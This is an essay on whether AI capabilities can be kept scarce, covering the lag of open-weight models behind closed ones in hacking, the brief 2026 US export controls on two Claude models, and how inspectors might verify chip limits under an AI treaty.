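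The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about 1,500 days after the first American test. The Chinese company Moonshot needed 64 days to catch up with an American AI model, although China has less than a tenth of the leading chips. The scarcity of chips has evidently not made AI equally scarce.

The true gap is probably wider than 64 days because, as Raschka notes, companies may have had better models in private before they released them. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* found open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret ones. A likely reason is that developers, knowingly or not, train on material that resembles the public questions. The gap is also longer for hacking, which matters more here than average ability. In October 2026, before Kimi's weights came out, the best open-weight model at hacking was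 6 to 7 months behind the closed ones, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Seven months gives defenders some time to use the closed model to find and repair flaws before everyone else gets a model as good. Two months is hardly enough, as many of WannaCry's victims found. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that the same open-weight model, GLM-5.3, has already turned published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the repairs reached users, for about $1,000 each.

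All of this spread happens because companies choose to publish their models' weights, so governments could in principle forbid it. The US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A US ban would not have bound Moonshot, a Chinese company.

Moonshot tried to make its published model less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, and could put back some of the missing material. The consultants behind the Baruch Plan had a similar, mistaken hope for "denatured" reactor fuel. Filtering might work better for subjects that a model cannot pick up from its general skills. It is poorly suited to hacking because hacking is so close to ordinary programming.

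### Eighteen days of controls on Claude

The American government has also tried to control models directly. On 12 June 2026, it applied export controls to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and ordered Anthropic to block access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut the models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality as they logged in. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

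The reason for the order was that users might get round the models' safeguards. In the opinion piece *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) replies that the request at issue only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do routinely. The order also did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had comparable hacking skills. While the order lasted, American defenders had to do without another American model, though foreign attackers could still use GPT-5.5.

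Lawyers doubted whether the order fitted the law. American export rules have covered software for decades, but Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent by Blocking* observes that they were written for separate transfers of identifiable things. Users abroad sent questions to Anthropic's computers and got answers back, but did not receive Claude's weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the order was aimed at the models themselves and not at particular answers, while the government's own guidance holds that merely being able to access controlled information does not count as a release.

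Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, places the episode in a longer history, in which controls on intangible goods such as software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical ones. Customs officers can inspect a crate of chips, but they have no shipment to inspect when someone sends a file. The classic case is the failed American attempt to restrict encryption. In 2013, the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, also added software for breaking into computers to their control list. The definition was so vague that it covered the tools security staff use to test their own systems, and after protests the US Commerce Department withdrew its draft rule.

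Sherman's generalisation is sound, though the difference is one of degree. Epoch AI's figures suggest that smugglers have secretly moved large numbers of chips across borders, although Cody argues that chips, unlike models, are too heavy for this.

The Claude order is also a weaker example of his point than it first appears. One letter to one company immediately made two of the world's most capable models unavailable everywhere, which no government could do to Kimi or Ergo. The order was hard to sustain because it hurt honest users and a substitute was on sale. It may have achieved something, since Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards before the government lifted it. The episode suggests that a government can control a model as long as the weights stay with a company that obeys it. The hard part is then keeping the weights from being stolen and preventing rivals from publishing a model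 that is as good.

### What inspectors could count

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want to verify that the other was complying. Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, check their serial numbers against the manufacturer's records, and measure the electricity coming in. They could also ask for logs of how the chips had been used. But a count would not show what the chips had been doing, because the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. A developer could also divide one large training run into several that each fall below the limit. Inspectors could not establish that nobody had taken a copy of the weights.

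Inspectors would have to count chips very accurately. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world has the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Inspectors who accounted for 99.8 per cent of them would still have missed 40,000, more than enough for the three-month training run described above. Monitoring power use could also help. With their cooling, 30,000 H100s would draw something like 40 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes, which would be difficult to hide from a satellite or a power company. Scattering the chips among many buildings would make a project harder to spot, but also slower.

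Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that better technology will not remove the central difficulty. His example is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev offered three. Governments, not scientists, chose these numbers, based on how much uncertainty they would accept and how much spying they would risk. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

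With AI, Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. Logs detailed enough to show that a laboratory is following the rules may also reveal how it trains its models, which is the secret its rivals most want. If the laboratory hides those details, some doubt remains about whether it is complying. AI tools that can find violations in the logs can also work out secrets from them. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite any remaining doubt to demand more access, which puts the secrets at risk again. Chips that could prove cryptographically how they had been used, without disclosing the training method, might ease the problem.

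He therefore considers a smaller bargain, in which the two governments would tell each other about training runs above a certain size and let monitors check them. Both would keep the right to carry out such runs. This would be useful if both mainly feared being surprised. A government that expected a short lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to agree, because warning its rival would lose it that lead.

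Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He studied how inspectors fared under three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with two preparations, verifying limits on AI chips need not be harder than problems nuclear arms control has already managed. The first is to develop secure and affordable ways to check what a chip has done without exposing its owner's secrets. The second is to start an incomplete inspection system early, with powers that governments can extend quickly once they want to.

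Baker and Daley disagree less than their tone suggests. Nuclear negotiators often left out of a treaty what they could not verify, as they did with underground tests. An AI treaty could cover only the largest training runs, but it would miss dangerous models that need little compute. Baker's advice to start early has become more urgent since 2023. Hundreds of thousands of chips have now disappeared from legal channels, and inspectors would have to look for them without a reliable list. These chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's total as factories produce new ones, but better algorithms will let their owners do more with them.

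### Measuring scarcity

Governments could audit advanced chips to find out how well they can be controlled. They would pick a thousand serial numbers at random from the chips sold in the past three years and ask each owner to produce the chip within a week. If 3 per cent of all chips were missing, about twenty to forty owners would fail. Repeating the audit every year would show whether tracking was improving. If the missing share fell to a small fraction of 1 per cent and stayed there, chips would be starting to resemble fissile material in how well they can be tracked. If it stayed at several per cent despite a serious effort, that would support the AI Frontiers essay.

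The key measure of whether weights stay scarce is how long a particular dangerous ability stays out of every model that anyone can download. Testers could define the ability in advance, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without help, and record the time between the first closed model to manage it and the first open-weight model to do the same. For hacking skills, that gap is currently around half a year. If governments persuaded or compelled developers everywhere to extend it to five years, they would have limited the spread of one ability much as they limited the spread of the bomb. They would have to do so while the number of chips needed to train such a model kept falling.
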